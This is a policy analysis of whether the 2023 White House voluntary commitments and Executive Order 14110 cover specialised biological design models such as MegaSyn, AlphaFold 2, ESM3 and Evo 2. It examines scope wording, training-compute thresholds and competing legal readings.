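# Which 2023 AI safety instruments covered specialised hazardous AI systems

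## Specialised hazardous systems and how a document decides what it covers

Narrow AI, or specialised AI, is artificial intelligence built for a single task or a small set of related tasks, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Most of it is harmless. A specialised hazardous system is a narrow system whose one ability could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone to design a toxin or a pathogen. In 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the G7 group of large economies worked on five documents aimed at severe risks from AI, and drafters had to decide whether each document would cover these systems. A scope provision is the wording in a law, code or public statement that determines what it covers.

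Policy debate in 2023 centred on general-purpose AI rather than specialised systems. A foundation model is a model that developers train on broad data at scale and can then adapt to many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Frontier AI was the UK government's 2023 term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already defined the phrase differently in July, based on danger as well as capability.

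### Danger without generality

A system can be dangerous without being general, because someone who wants to cause harm may need help with only one difficult step. Biological design tools are the main example. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, use the term for systems that learn from biological data and can help design new proteins or other biological agents. They see two sources of risk. The first is accurate prediction, which reduces the rounds of experiments a team needs, whether it is making a vaccine or a weapon. The second is design ability, which might yield pathogens that spread more easily or do more damage than any known one, or that evade the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders.

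In late 2023 Moulange and colleagues knew of no public case in which anyone had used such a tool to cause harm. They expected misuse to come first from well-resourced groups such as state weapons programmes, because making and delivering a biological agent remains hard. Researchers still disagree about the risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) cites some who think current biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk, and others who think AI is highly likely to help people develop biological or chemical weapons.

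### Four test systems

The best-known demonstration came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company that normally uses its molecule generator, MegaSyn, to propose new medicines while avoiding toxicity. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues (2022) describe setting the software to seek toxicity instead, with the nerve agent VX as the model to imitate. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the run took under six hours on a 2015 Mac and produced 40,000 substances. These included VX, other known chemical weapons and many molecules that appeared to be new. The toxicity of the new molecules was only predicted by software, and making a weapon would take much more than a list of molecules.

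AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. It draws on databases of similar sequences, because amino acids that changed together during evolution probably sit close together in the folded protein. Moulange and colleagues count AlphaFold 2 as a biological design tool, although it does not invent proteins, because a reliable prediction of shape helps anyone who is designing one.

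EvolutionaryScale launched ESM3, a model that invents proteins, on 25 June 2024, according to Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3* (2024). The model handles a protein's sequence, structure and function at once. A user enters whichever parts are known, and the model fills in the rest. If the user enters nothing, it generates a new protein. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes a fluorescent protein that the company made this way and tested in the laboratory. Its sequence is only 58% similar to that of its closest known relative, and it glows about as brightly as natural fluorescent proteins. ESM3 comes in several sizes, and anyone can download a small open version.

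In February 2025, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues presented Evo 2, a model that works on DNA, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Most of them were at the Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip company Nvidia. The model estimates how plausible a DNA sequence is, which lets researchers infer whether a mutation is likely to do damage. It can also extend a sequence, and Brixi and colleagues used it to generate sequences as long as a small bacterial genome or a yeast chromosome. They released the model, its code and its training data to the public.

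MegaSyn and AlphaFold 2 existed in 2023. ESM3 and Evo 2 came later, so this report uses them to check whether wording from 2023 covers systems its drafters could not have had in mind.

### Training computation

Several scope provisions depend on training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. People write it as a power of ten and often abbreviate the unit to FLOP, for floating-point operation. The usual estimate needs two numbers:

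training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens processed

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are small pieces of training data, such as parts of words, single amino acids or single letters of DNA. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to correct the parameters takes about four more per parameter, which makes six.

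The second number has to include repeats, because a model that passes over the same data twice does the work twice. ESM3 shows how much this matters. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, report that the largest version has 98.5 billion parameters and went through 430,000 training steps of about 4.19 million tokens each. That comes to roughly 1.8 trillion tokens, and the estimate is

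6 × (98.5 × 10^9) × (1.8 × 10^12) ≈ 1.06 × 10^24

which agrees with the 1.07 × 10^24 that Hayes and colleagues give. EvolutionaryScale also advertises 771 billion unique tokens, a count that leaves repeats out. Anyone who put that figure into the formula would get about 4.6 × 10^23, less than half the true total. Brixi and colleagues print the 771 billion next to the 1.07 × 10^24 in a comparison of models, and the two do not belong together.

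A second error matters more for regulation. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest ESM3. Hayes and colleagues report only 2.7 × 10^21, about 400 times less, for that model, which is the open version with 1.4 billion parameters. The open model is therefore well below the threshold of 10^23 operations in both American and European rules, while the largest ESM3 is above it.

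The formula fails for AlphaFold 2. *FastFold* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model has 93 million parameters and was trained on about 11.5 million samples of 256 to 384 amino acids. Counting each amino acid as a token gives less than 2 × 10^18 operations, which is far too low because the model also processes a grid of every amino acid paired with every other, along with many related sequences. Epoch AI's alternative method starts from the hardware. *FastFold* reports that training used 128 cores of Google's TPUv3 chip for about 11 days. At the chip's rated speed of around 61 trillion operations per second per core, that allows at most 7.5 × 10^21 operations. Epoch AI says large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of the rated speed, so 2 to 4 × 10^21 is a fair guess, though the total could be lower because AlphaFold 2 uses chips inefficiently.

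| System | Takes in | Gives out | Parameters | Training computation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaSyn | data on molecules and their toxicity | candidate molecules | unclear | unclear | 2022 (experiment) |
| AlphaFold 2 | amino acid sequence | three-dimensional structure | 93 million | roughly 2–4 × 10^21 | 2021 |
| ESM3, largest | partial sequence, structure or function | completed or new protein | 98.5 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | June 2024 |
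| ESM3, open | the same | the same | 1.4 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | June 2024 |
| Evo 2, largest | DNA sequence | predictions, new DNA | 40.3 billion | 2.25 × 10^24 | February 2025 |

Even the largest of these models used much less training compute than leading language models. Brixi and colleagues list Meta's language model Llama 3.1 at 3.64 × 10^25, about 16 times the figure for Evo 2 and 34 times that for the largest ESM3. A smaller version of Evo 2 has 6.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives about 9 × 10^22.

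### Qualifying conditions

A scope provision consists of one or more qualifying conditions, each a single test applied to a system. How the drafters combine the conditions matters as much as what they are. Adding a condition narrows the coverage if a system must meet all of them, but widens it if meeting any one is enough.

Generality is the most common condition and the hardest to define. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that training data count as broad if they bear on many economically or strategically useful tasks, as a large web crawl would but weather data would not. They also treat a model that only generates music as having a narrow range of uses. AlphaFold 2 plainly fails such a test. ESM3 and Evo 2 are harder to place because each performs many tasks within a single field. Brixi and colleagues call Evo 2 a "biological foundation model" and stress its generalist abilities, but it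 reads and writes only DNA. A drafter can decide either way whether breadth within one domain is enough, or may unintentionally leave the question open.

A condition can instead compare a system's performance with that of existing models. Whether the system is covered then depends on which models it is compared with. ESM3 was among the leading models in its field when it was released, but it would rank last on any test that required answering questions in English.

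Some drafters define coverage by what a model produces. A condition requiring text, speech or image output excludes a protein model, however capable it is, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that European guidance on the AI Act excludes ESM3 in this way. A condition on training data can instead single out biology. If limited to biological sequences, it would cover ESM3 and Evo 2 but miss MegaSyn, which works with small molecules. It would also cover models whose developers had removed the most worrying data. Brixi and colleagues excluded from Evo 2's training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. They found no correlation between Evo 2's scores and the measured fitness of proteins from human viruses, but caution that further training for a specific task might undo the protection.

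Size and training computation are convenient criteria because a developer can work them out before training begins and a regulator can check them without judging what a model can do. They work less well for specialised systems, many of which are small. Moulange and colleagues calculate that RoseTTAFold, an open-source protein-folding model with 130 million parameters, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations and about $10,000 to train. With the higher chip speed that Epoch AI assumes for the same hardware, the total would be nearer 1.5 × 10^21, still less than a sixtieth of 10^23. Models below a fixed threshold also grow more capable over time because, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, better algorithms let developers get more ability from the same number of operations.

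The last kind of condition is dangerous ability itself. This is closest to what the drafters care about, and it is the natural way to cover a system like MegaSyn. It can also distinguish between models that every other test would treat alike. Hayes and colleagues compared the open ESM3 with a version trained with the same amount of computation on unfiltered data. Filtering cut the correlation between the model's predictions and the measured fitness of viral proteins from 0.28 to 0.17, and left its performance on other proteins almost unchanged. However, someone has to assess a model's ability before anyone knows whether the rule applies, and the developers whose models most need testing may never test them.

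A hazard list names the dangers that developers or governments should look for in the systems a document already covers, such as cyberattacks or CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. It is easy to mistake for a qualifying condition, which determines whether the document covers a system at all. If a document applies only to general-purpose models, it does not require the developer of a protein model to check for pathogen design, even if biological weapons come first on its hazard list.

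### The definition in *Frontier AI Regulation*

Anderljung and colleagues, who came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities and think tanks, combined two of these conditions, generality and potential danger. They defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They wrote "could" because many of the safeguards they proposed would apply before anyone knew what a model was able to do. Their examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert to make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control.

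"Frontier AI Regulation" explicitly excludes narrow models from its definition of frontier AI, "even when these models could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Its examples are models that optimise the toxicity of compounds or the virulence of pathogens. The paper argues that more targeted rules suit such models better because the harm they cause is intended, or at least foreseen, whereas frontier models can develop dangerous abilities that their developers did not expect. It adds that existing law should already cover the deliberate creation of dangerous narrow models, and that changing the law where it does not would be "appropriate and urgent". The definition still includes foundation models that someone could adapt into a narrow but severe threat.

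The exclusion therefore rested on the assumption that somebody else would deal with narrow systems. That reasoning fits a model built to maximise toxicity better than it fits AlphaFold 2 or ESM3, whose developers had medicine and research in mind and where any misuse would come from other people. Anderljung and colleagues also cited the 2022 drug-discovery experiment as evidence that AI was beginning to help with weapon design, although that experiment used a narrow system of the kind their definition leaves out.

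"Frontier AI Regulation" said that its definition of frontier AI was not yet precise enough for law. Some co-authors would have preferred to define frontier AI by the novelty and breadth of its capabilities, which avoids having to judge danger first. The paper gave 10^26 operations as an example of a simple threshold. The executive order of October 2023 used the same number, and the UK government used the word "frontier" to frame its November summit. The paper may have influenced these choices, but the overlap doesn't prove that it did.

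### The five instruments of 2023

- 21 July: the White House voluntary commitments, which seven American AI companies made first and others joined later. Not binding.
- 30 October: the US executive order on AI. Binding on federal agencies, which it directed to impose reporting duties on some companies.
- 30 October: the G7 Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Voluntary.
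- 1–2 November: the UK summit at Bletchley Park, with its declaration and the discussion papers that the government published around it. Not binding.
- 8–9 December: political agreement on the EU AI Act, at the end of the trilogue, the closed negotiation between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The Act is binding law, but it entered into force only in August 2024 and its duties took effect in stages after that.

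## The White House voluntary commitments of July 2023

The earliest of the five instruments is a list of eight promises that AI companies made to President Joe Biden's administration. Seven companies signed on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple's signing in July 2024, reported in Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), brought the total to 16.

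None of the first seven companies to sign specialised in biological design tools, but at least one had built such a tool, since AlphaFold 2 came from Google DeepMind. The commitments could therefore have covered some specialised systems if their wording had allowed it.

### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the July commitments. The most detailed is a commitment to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Another is to protect model weights, the trained parameters that give a model its abilities.

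| | What the companies promised | Limited to models "in scope"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red-team models, using both staff and outsiders | Yes, for the testing itself |
| 2 | Work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments | No, but refers to "frontier AI safety" |
| 3 | Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Yes |
| 4 | Reward outsiders who report flaws | Yes |
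| 5 | Help users to recognise AI-generated audio and images | Yes |
| 6 | Publish reports on what models can do, their limits and their safety tests | Yes |
| 7 | Research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy | No |
| 8 | Develop frontier AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | No, but refers to "frontier AI systems" |

The text has no enforcement terms. A company that broke its public promises might still face action for deceptive practices from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, according to a note from the time by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*.

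### The scope sentence

Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as models more powerful than any then released. The released models listed for comparison are the language models GPT-4 (OpenAI), Claude 2 (Anthropic), PaLM 2 (Google) and Titan (Amazon), and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

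The opening condition is odd if read literally, because none of the eight commitments names a particular model. The sensible reading is that the limit applies wherever a commitment refers to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope", as five of them do.

"Generative" normally describes a model that produces new content, and the White House did not define it further. AlphaFold 2 works out the shape of an existing protein, so most people would call it predictive. Counting the predicted shape as new content would make almost every model generative. MegaSyn, ESM3 and Evo 2 clearly qualify because they propose molecules, proteins or DNA sequences that may never have existed. The condition depends on the type of output rather than the danger, although accurate prediction carries risks of its own.

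The phrase "overall more powerful" is much harder to apply. The text gives no benchmark, training computation threshold or procedure for deciding. Even the largest ESM3 and Evo 2 models fall well short of leading language models if power means training computation, but ESM3 might easily beat GPT-4 if it means skill at designing proteins. The word "overall" suggests adding up abilities across many tasks. On that reading, a model that works only with proteins would not qualify, however well it designed them.

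The mention of DALL-E 2 complicates this reading. DALL-E 2 produces only images, and nobody would have called it more powerful overall than GPT-4, so there would have been no reason to mention it if every model had to beat GPT-4. The drafters evidently expected to compare image generators with other image generators, so producing only one type of output did not exclude a model.

It is less clear whether the same method extends to proteins. The wording allows it, but there is little sign that anyone intended it. The bracket begins with "e.g.", so the named models are examples and other categories could also count. A protein generator would then be in scope if it outperformed every protein generator already released. But image generation is the only separate category the drafters named, and all the models in the bracket are consumer or business products that produce text or pictures.

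Davis Wright Tremaine read the sentence as covering only the next generation of generative models, which excludes everything on the market in July 2023, including AlphaFold 2. The text does not settle whether the "current" frontier stays where it was then or moves with each release. If it stays fixed, every later model that beats GPT-4 is in scope, but if it moves, only a model that beats all those already released is, and a company releasing the second-best model in the world would not have to red-team it under the commitments.

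### The hazard list

The companies promised to test a narrow class of models for a wide range of dangers. In red-teaming, they agreed to give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, including ways a system could make weapons easier to design or acquire. They also promised to examine cyberattack abilities, the use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as discrimination. Wang and colleagues' summary of this list includes nuclear threats, which the White House text does not mention.

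The first item could almost describe the MegaSyn experiment. But the companies promised this testing only for "all major public releases of new models within scope". The commitments therefore don't call for chemical weapons testing of a molecule generator that is outside the scope or that its owner keeps in-house.

The introduction to the July document more broadly describes a duty to assess the biological, cybersecurity and societal risks of companies' AI systems, without limiting the duty to systems of a certain power or type. But that passage sets out the principles behind the document and is not one of the eight commitments. The red-teaming commitment also includes a promise, without that limit, to advance research on making AI systems more robust against misuse, but a company could keep this promise without testing any specialised model.

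The limit also does not apply to three entire commitments. The second commitment is the most relevant to specialised hazardous systems, because it covers information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities" without restricting the kind of model. A company that found its protein model could help to design a toxin would have some reason under this commitment to tell others. But the companies promised only to "work toward" sharing, and the commitment does not oblige them to look for such capabilities. The concrete step was to set up or join a forum on frontier AI safety. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies met the forum requirement through membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-run group. They credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with the government.

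The seventh commitment is mainly about bias, privacy and the protection of children, although it includes a general promise to manage "the risks of AI". The eighth is about the benefits of frontier systems, although a specialised system might do well at one of its examples, early cancer detection.

### The CNAS reading

Three days after the announcement, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published its researchers' comments in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Tim Fist pointed out that the commitments did not cover systems as capable as GPT-4 or less capable. He added that they seemed to leave out "more narrow-purpose systems" without GPT-4's breadth of abilities.

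Fist was right to write "seems". The scope sentence does not explicitly require a model to be broad or general, and only the word "overall" suggests that it must be. Fist quoted the sentence without its bracketed text, which includes the best counterexample, DALL-E 2, a model that also lacks GPT-4's breadth. His conclusion still holds for AlphaFold 2, because that model is not generative and was already public. The wording is unclear about a new protein generator, but it more likely excludes one.

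Other evidence suggests that Fist understood what the parties had in mind. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ee and O'Brien also took the commitments to be about general-purpose models, a term the July text never uses. OpenAI said in *Moving AI governance forward* that it would keep developing governance practices for "highly capable foundation models like the ones that we produce".

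Fist thought that regulating narrow systems would also be important, but that voluntary promises were the wrong tool for it. The seven companies included most of those able to build a frontier model, whereas far more organisations could build a narrow one, and getting promises from all the relevant companies would be nearly impossible. Some protein models, such as RoseTTAFold, cost little to train, which supports his argument. This explains why the White House could not have covered all narrow systems through voluntary promises, but not why the seven companies could not have promised to test their own.

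In the same document, Fist's colleague Caleb Withers gave AlphaFold 2 and the toxic-molecule experiment as examples of scientific abilities that someone might misuse. Withers welcomed the emphasis on outside testing because there was no easy way to find all such abilities. By Fist's reading, that testing would not have applied to either example.

Even if the commitments had fully covered openly published biological models, they would have had limited effects on them. The third commitment protects only unreleased weights, so a developer could publish the weights of a model like Evo 2 without breaking it. Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies did not say how they would decide whether to release weights, or how red-teaming results would affect a decision to launch. The commitment to mark audio and images would be irrelevant to a model that writes DNA. A developer would mainly have had to test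 for biological risks, offer rewards for reported flaws and publish a report.

### The September rewording

The eight companies that joined in September signed a version that defined its scope differently. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compares a new model with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", so each company had to test any generative model that was more powerful overall than its own previous best. Under the July wording, a company whose models lagged behind GPT-4 might never have had a model in scope.

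The change would unexpectedly bring some specialised systems into scope. If a company makes only protein generators, a new model would be compared with its most advanced protein generator, and a better one would be covered. However, no specialist biology company signed. For a company that makes several kinds of model, the new wording covers specialised systems less well than the old, because the White House dropped the bracketed text that treated image generators separately.

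Nvidia signed the commitments in September 2023, and its researchers later helped to develop Evo 2, a DNA model. It is unclear whether the commitments covered Evo 2, because the text does not specify whether a DNA model can be "overall more powerful" than Nvidia's best language model, or whether a project shared with the Arc Institute and Stanford counts as a model that Nvidia produced.

Two smaller edits have opposite implications for specialised models. The September introduction describes the subject as "generative AI (foundation) model technology", where the July version had "AI technology". This makes it seem less likely that the drafters had a small single-purpose generator such as MegaSyn in mind. But red-teamers now had to consider each hazard only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", which would suit a specialised model better than the July list because testers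 could concentrate on pathogens and skip self-replication.

### Status in 2025 and 2026

The commitments have no end date. The companies intended to keep them until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but the text does not specify which country's regulations would count. By late 2026 the United States still had no such federal law. However, Anthropic's framework for complying with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, already covered testing and the protection of model weights. A company could argue that laws like SB 53 have replaced at least some of its commitments.

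No government act appears to have cancelled the commitments. Wang and colleagues note that they survived when the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order. The entry *Voluntary Commitments to US Government from Companies developing Artificial Intelligence Systems* in Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists their status as "adopted" and the September 2023 round as the latest event. Political interest faded, however. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute, a policy group, told FedScoop that he expected the Trump administration to put much less pressure on companies to be open about their work.

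In March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reported that Anthropic, one of the signatories, had removed the commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) also reported the response of Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, that the company still intended to honour them. The transparency pages that Anthropic updated in July 2026 link its safety practices to the G7 code and to promises made at the 2024 Seoul summit, but do not cite the White House commitments alongside them. This omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, since many of the practices overlap.

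Wang and colleagues assessed how well companies kept the eight commitments by dividing them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looking for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every type of risk on the hazard list. Companies may have done more than they disclosed, since most of the commitments did not require publication. For indicators tied to a model, the researchers examined only each company's flagship model, and they acknowledged that other models might also be in scope. The scores are therefore little evidence of how signatories treated any specialised systems they had.

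A new White House accord followed on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes it as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed again, as did Nvidia, which had been in the second group of 2023 signatories. xAI also signed. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord also raises the possibility of later making these steps law. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

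## The US executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their voluntary commitments. An executive order instructs federal agencies, so it could lead to binding duties for companies. The order deals with specialised biological models in several sections that do not fit together well. The definition in section 3(k) leaves most of these models out, but an interim reporting threshold in section 4.2(b) seems to cover the largest. Section 4.4 addresses them separately, through studies and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

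### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

The order's main duties for AI developers concern what it calls dual-use foundation models. Under section 3(k), a model of this kind meets five conditions:

- Its training data are broad.
- It generally uses self-supervision.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

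A model has to meet all five conditions. Unlike Anderljung and colleagues' paper on frontier AI, the order does not explicitly exclude narrow models, but its conditions on breadth and size have much the same effect.

The order does not define how varied training data must be to count as broad. AlphaFold 2's data probably would not qualify on any reading, because they cover one kind of information about one kind of molecule. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), its developers trained it on experimentally measured structures for about 200,000 unique protein sequences. Evo 2 is harder to classify because its training data include genomes from every domain of life, which is broad by a biologist's standards, but consist only of DNA. Genomes might pass Anderljung and colleagues' test of usefulness for many tasks, since they matter to medicine, farming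 and industry. But weather data matter to those fields too, and Anderljung and colleagues called them narrow.

In self-supervised training, a developer hides part of the data, such as part of a sentence or a protein, and the model learns by predicting the missing part. ESM3 and Evo 2 learn this way. AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out, which is supervised training. But the word "generally" weakens this condition. It may mean only that models of this type usually use self-supervision, in which case a model that doesn't could still qualify.

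The condition on parameters is the easiest to check, and it excludes most specialised models. "Tens of billions" presumably means 10 billion or more, although a strict reader could take the plural to mean at least 20 billion. AlphaFold 2 (93 million parameters), the open ESM3 (1.4 billion) and the smaller Evo 2 (6.5 billion) all have too few. The largest ESM3 and the largest Evo 2 meet the condition on either reading.

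The requirement for a wide range of contexts raises the same problem as the requirement for broad data. Someone could use Evo 2 to study an inherited disease, a crop or an industrial microbe. Those could count as three contexts or as one, the analysis of DNA.

The last condition is that the model might pose a serious risk, and the order gives three examples. A model could enable powerful cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or make it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. Specialised biological tools do not fit the CBRN example well, because a list of amino acids is of little use to someone who cannot make and test a protein. Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come first from well-resourced groups, which would have their own experts. But the order introduces its examples with "such as", so a model that greatly helped an expert weapons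 programme could still meet the condition.

The phrase "easily modified" also makes this condition wider than it first appears. The MegaSyn experiment, for example, mainly required changing the software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Under the order, a model still meets the definition if its developer gives users a version with safeguards. Leaving dangerous data out of training, as Evo 2's developers did with certain viruses, limits the model itself and not just what users can do with it. This might take a model outside the definition, unless further training could easily restore the missing ability.

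| Condition | MegaSyn | AlphaFold 2 | ESM3, open | ESM3, largest | Evo 2, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad data | no | no | doubtful | doubtful | doubtful |
| Self-supervision | unclear | mostly no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tens of billions of parameters | almost certainly no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Wide range of contexts | no | no | doubtful | doubtful | doubtful |
| High performance at dangerous tasks | probably | doubtful | doubtful | unclear | unclear |

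MegaSyn has the best-documented dangerous ability of the five systems, but it clearly falls outside the order's definition because it can do little else. The largest ESM3 and Evo 2 meet the definition only if breadth within biology is enough.

The definition also limited other parts of the order. Section 4.6, for example, required the Commerce Department to consult the public about dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. The consultation therefore excluded small open biological tools, although anyone could download and modify them.

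### The 10^26 and 10^23 thresholds

Section 4.2(a) told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models". The companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected training and the weights from theft or attack, and how the models had performed in red-team tests. Until official testing guidance was ready, they had to include the results of any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

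Section 4.2(b) required Commerce to define the technical conditions that would make a model subject to these reports. Until it did so, the reporting requirements applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. For a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

A protein model trained with 10^24 operations is therefore at ten times the biological threshold but only a hundredth of the general one. Training the largest ESM3 model took almost exactly that many operations.

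| Model | Training computation | Relative to 10^23 | Relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | roughly 2–4 × 10^21 | 2–4% | 0.002–0.004% |
| ESM3, open | 2.7 × 10^21 | 2.7% | 0.0027% |
| Evo 2, smaller | about 9.4 × 10^22 | 94% | 0.094% |
| ESM3, largest | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10.7 times | 1.07% |
| Evo 2, largest | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22.5 times | 2.25% |

The largest ESM3, a protein model, was over the lower threshold. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 used far more training computation but was still well below its threshold of 10^26.

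The order does not define "primarily" or "biological sequence data", or explain why it uses either number. Evo 2 is a simple case because it was trained only on DNA. ESM3 was trained on protein sequences, but also on protein structures and descriptions of what proteins do. Most readers would probably still count it as trained primarily on sequence data, because the structures and descriptions belong to proteins whose sequences it was also trained on. A model trained on both scientific papers and DNA would be harder to classify, because its developer could measure the share of sequence data by tokens, file size or computation and get different answers.

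### Two readings of the reporting duty

Section 4.2(a) covers dual-use foundation models, while section 4.2(b) covers "any model" over a threshold. These are not the same systems, and there are two plausible ways to combine the sections.

One reading treats the thresholds as a filter. A company must report only if it is developing a potential dual-use foundation model and that model also exceeds the relevant threshold. This fits section 4.2(a), which imposes the duty on developers of such models and requires information about nothing else. It also fits the term "technical conditions", which suggests an extra test for models already within the definition. However, under this reading the biological threshold would apply to very few models, because a model trained primarily on biological sequences has, on the ordinary view, not been trained on broad data. Lawyers usually avoid an interpretation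 that makes a clause pointless, and the drafters must have had some models in mind when they wrote this one.

On the other reading, the thresholds temporarily replaced the definition, so any model over the relevant threshold would count until Commerce wrote its own criteria. The words "any model" support this, and so does the word "potential" in section 4.2(a), since a company or regulator cannot always know in advance whether a model will meet all five conditions. This reading is weak because companies had to report on "dual-use foundation models", so a protein company could have accepted that its model was over the 10^23 threshold and then answered that it had no such models to describe.

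A generous view of breadth would remove some of the conflict. If breadth within biology is enough, the largest ESM3 and Evo 2 might meet the definition as well as exceed the threshold, provided they are also dangerous enough. But this does not help with smaller models. The smaller Evo 2 has too few parameters for the definition. With about 2.6 trillion training tokens instead of 2.4 trillion, it would have passed 10^23 operations:

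6 × (6.5 × 10^9) × (2.6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^23

Such a model would exceed the reporting threshold while failing the definition on size alone, however one reads "broad data".

The substitute reading of section 4.2(b) seems better, mainly because it gives the biological threshold a purpose. But it is far from certain, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting would have had a reasonable argument against it.

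The dispute is more about what the president told Commerce to do than what it had the power to do. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries that support national defence. According to Commerce's proposed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Act allows the president to require reports from "any person" when this is necessary or appropriate for administering it. Commerce could probably have used that power to question developers of protein models even if the order did not require it.

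### How Commerce applied the thresholds

The order gave Commerce 90 days to impose a reporting duty on companies. On 26 January 2024, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. This selection suggests that Commerce started from the definition rather than the thresholds, but it does not show whether any biology company received the survey.

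In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule with a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for models. The proposed rule did not include the threshold for biological models. In a single sentence of the Federal Register notice, Commerce said that a "separate survey" would cover biological models trained with more than 10^23 operations.

This would have changed how closely the government followed biological models. Under the proposed rule, companies would have notified Commerce every quarter of any large training run under way or planned for the next six months. A company that stopped would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. A separate survey, by contrast, could have been a single set of questions. There was also a risk of a gap, because the thresholds in section 4.2(b) applied only until Commerce defined its own conditions. If a final rule had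 counted as doing so, reporting on biological models would have depended entirely on the survey.

The proposal repeats the order's ambiguity. Its introduction describes the reporting requirements as intended for dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions, which is the filter reading. The draft regulation defines that term in full but does not use it in the threshold, which applies to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. This is the substitute reading. Once a company had notified Commerce, the department would have asked mainly about dual-use foundation models, but it could also have asked about other "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", which would have covered a model outside the definition.

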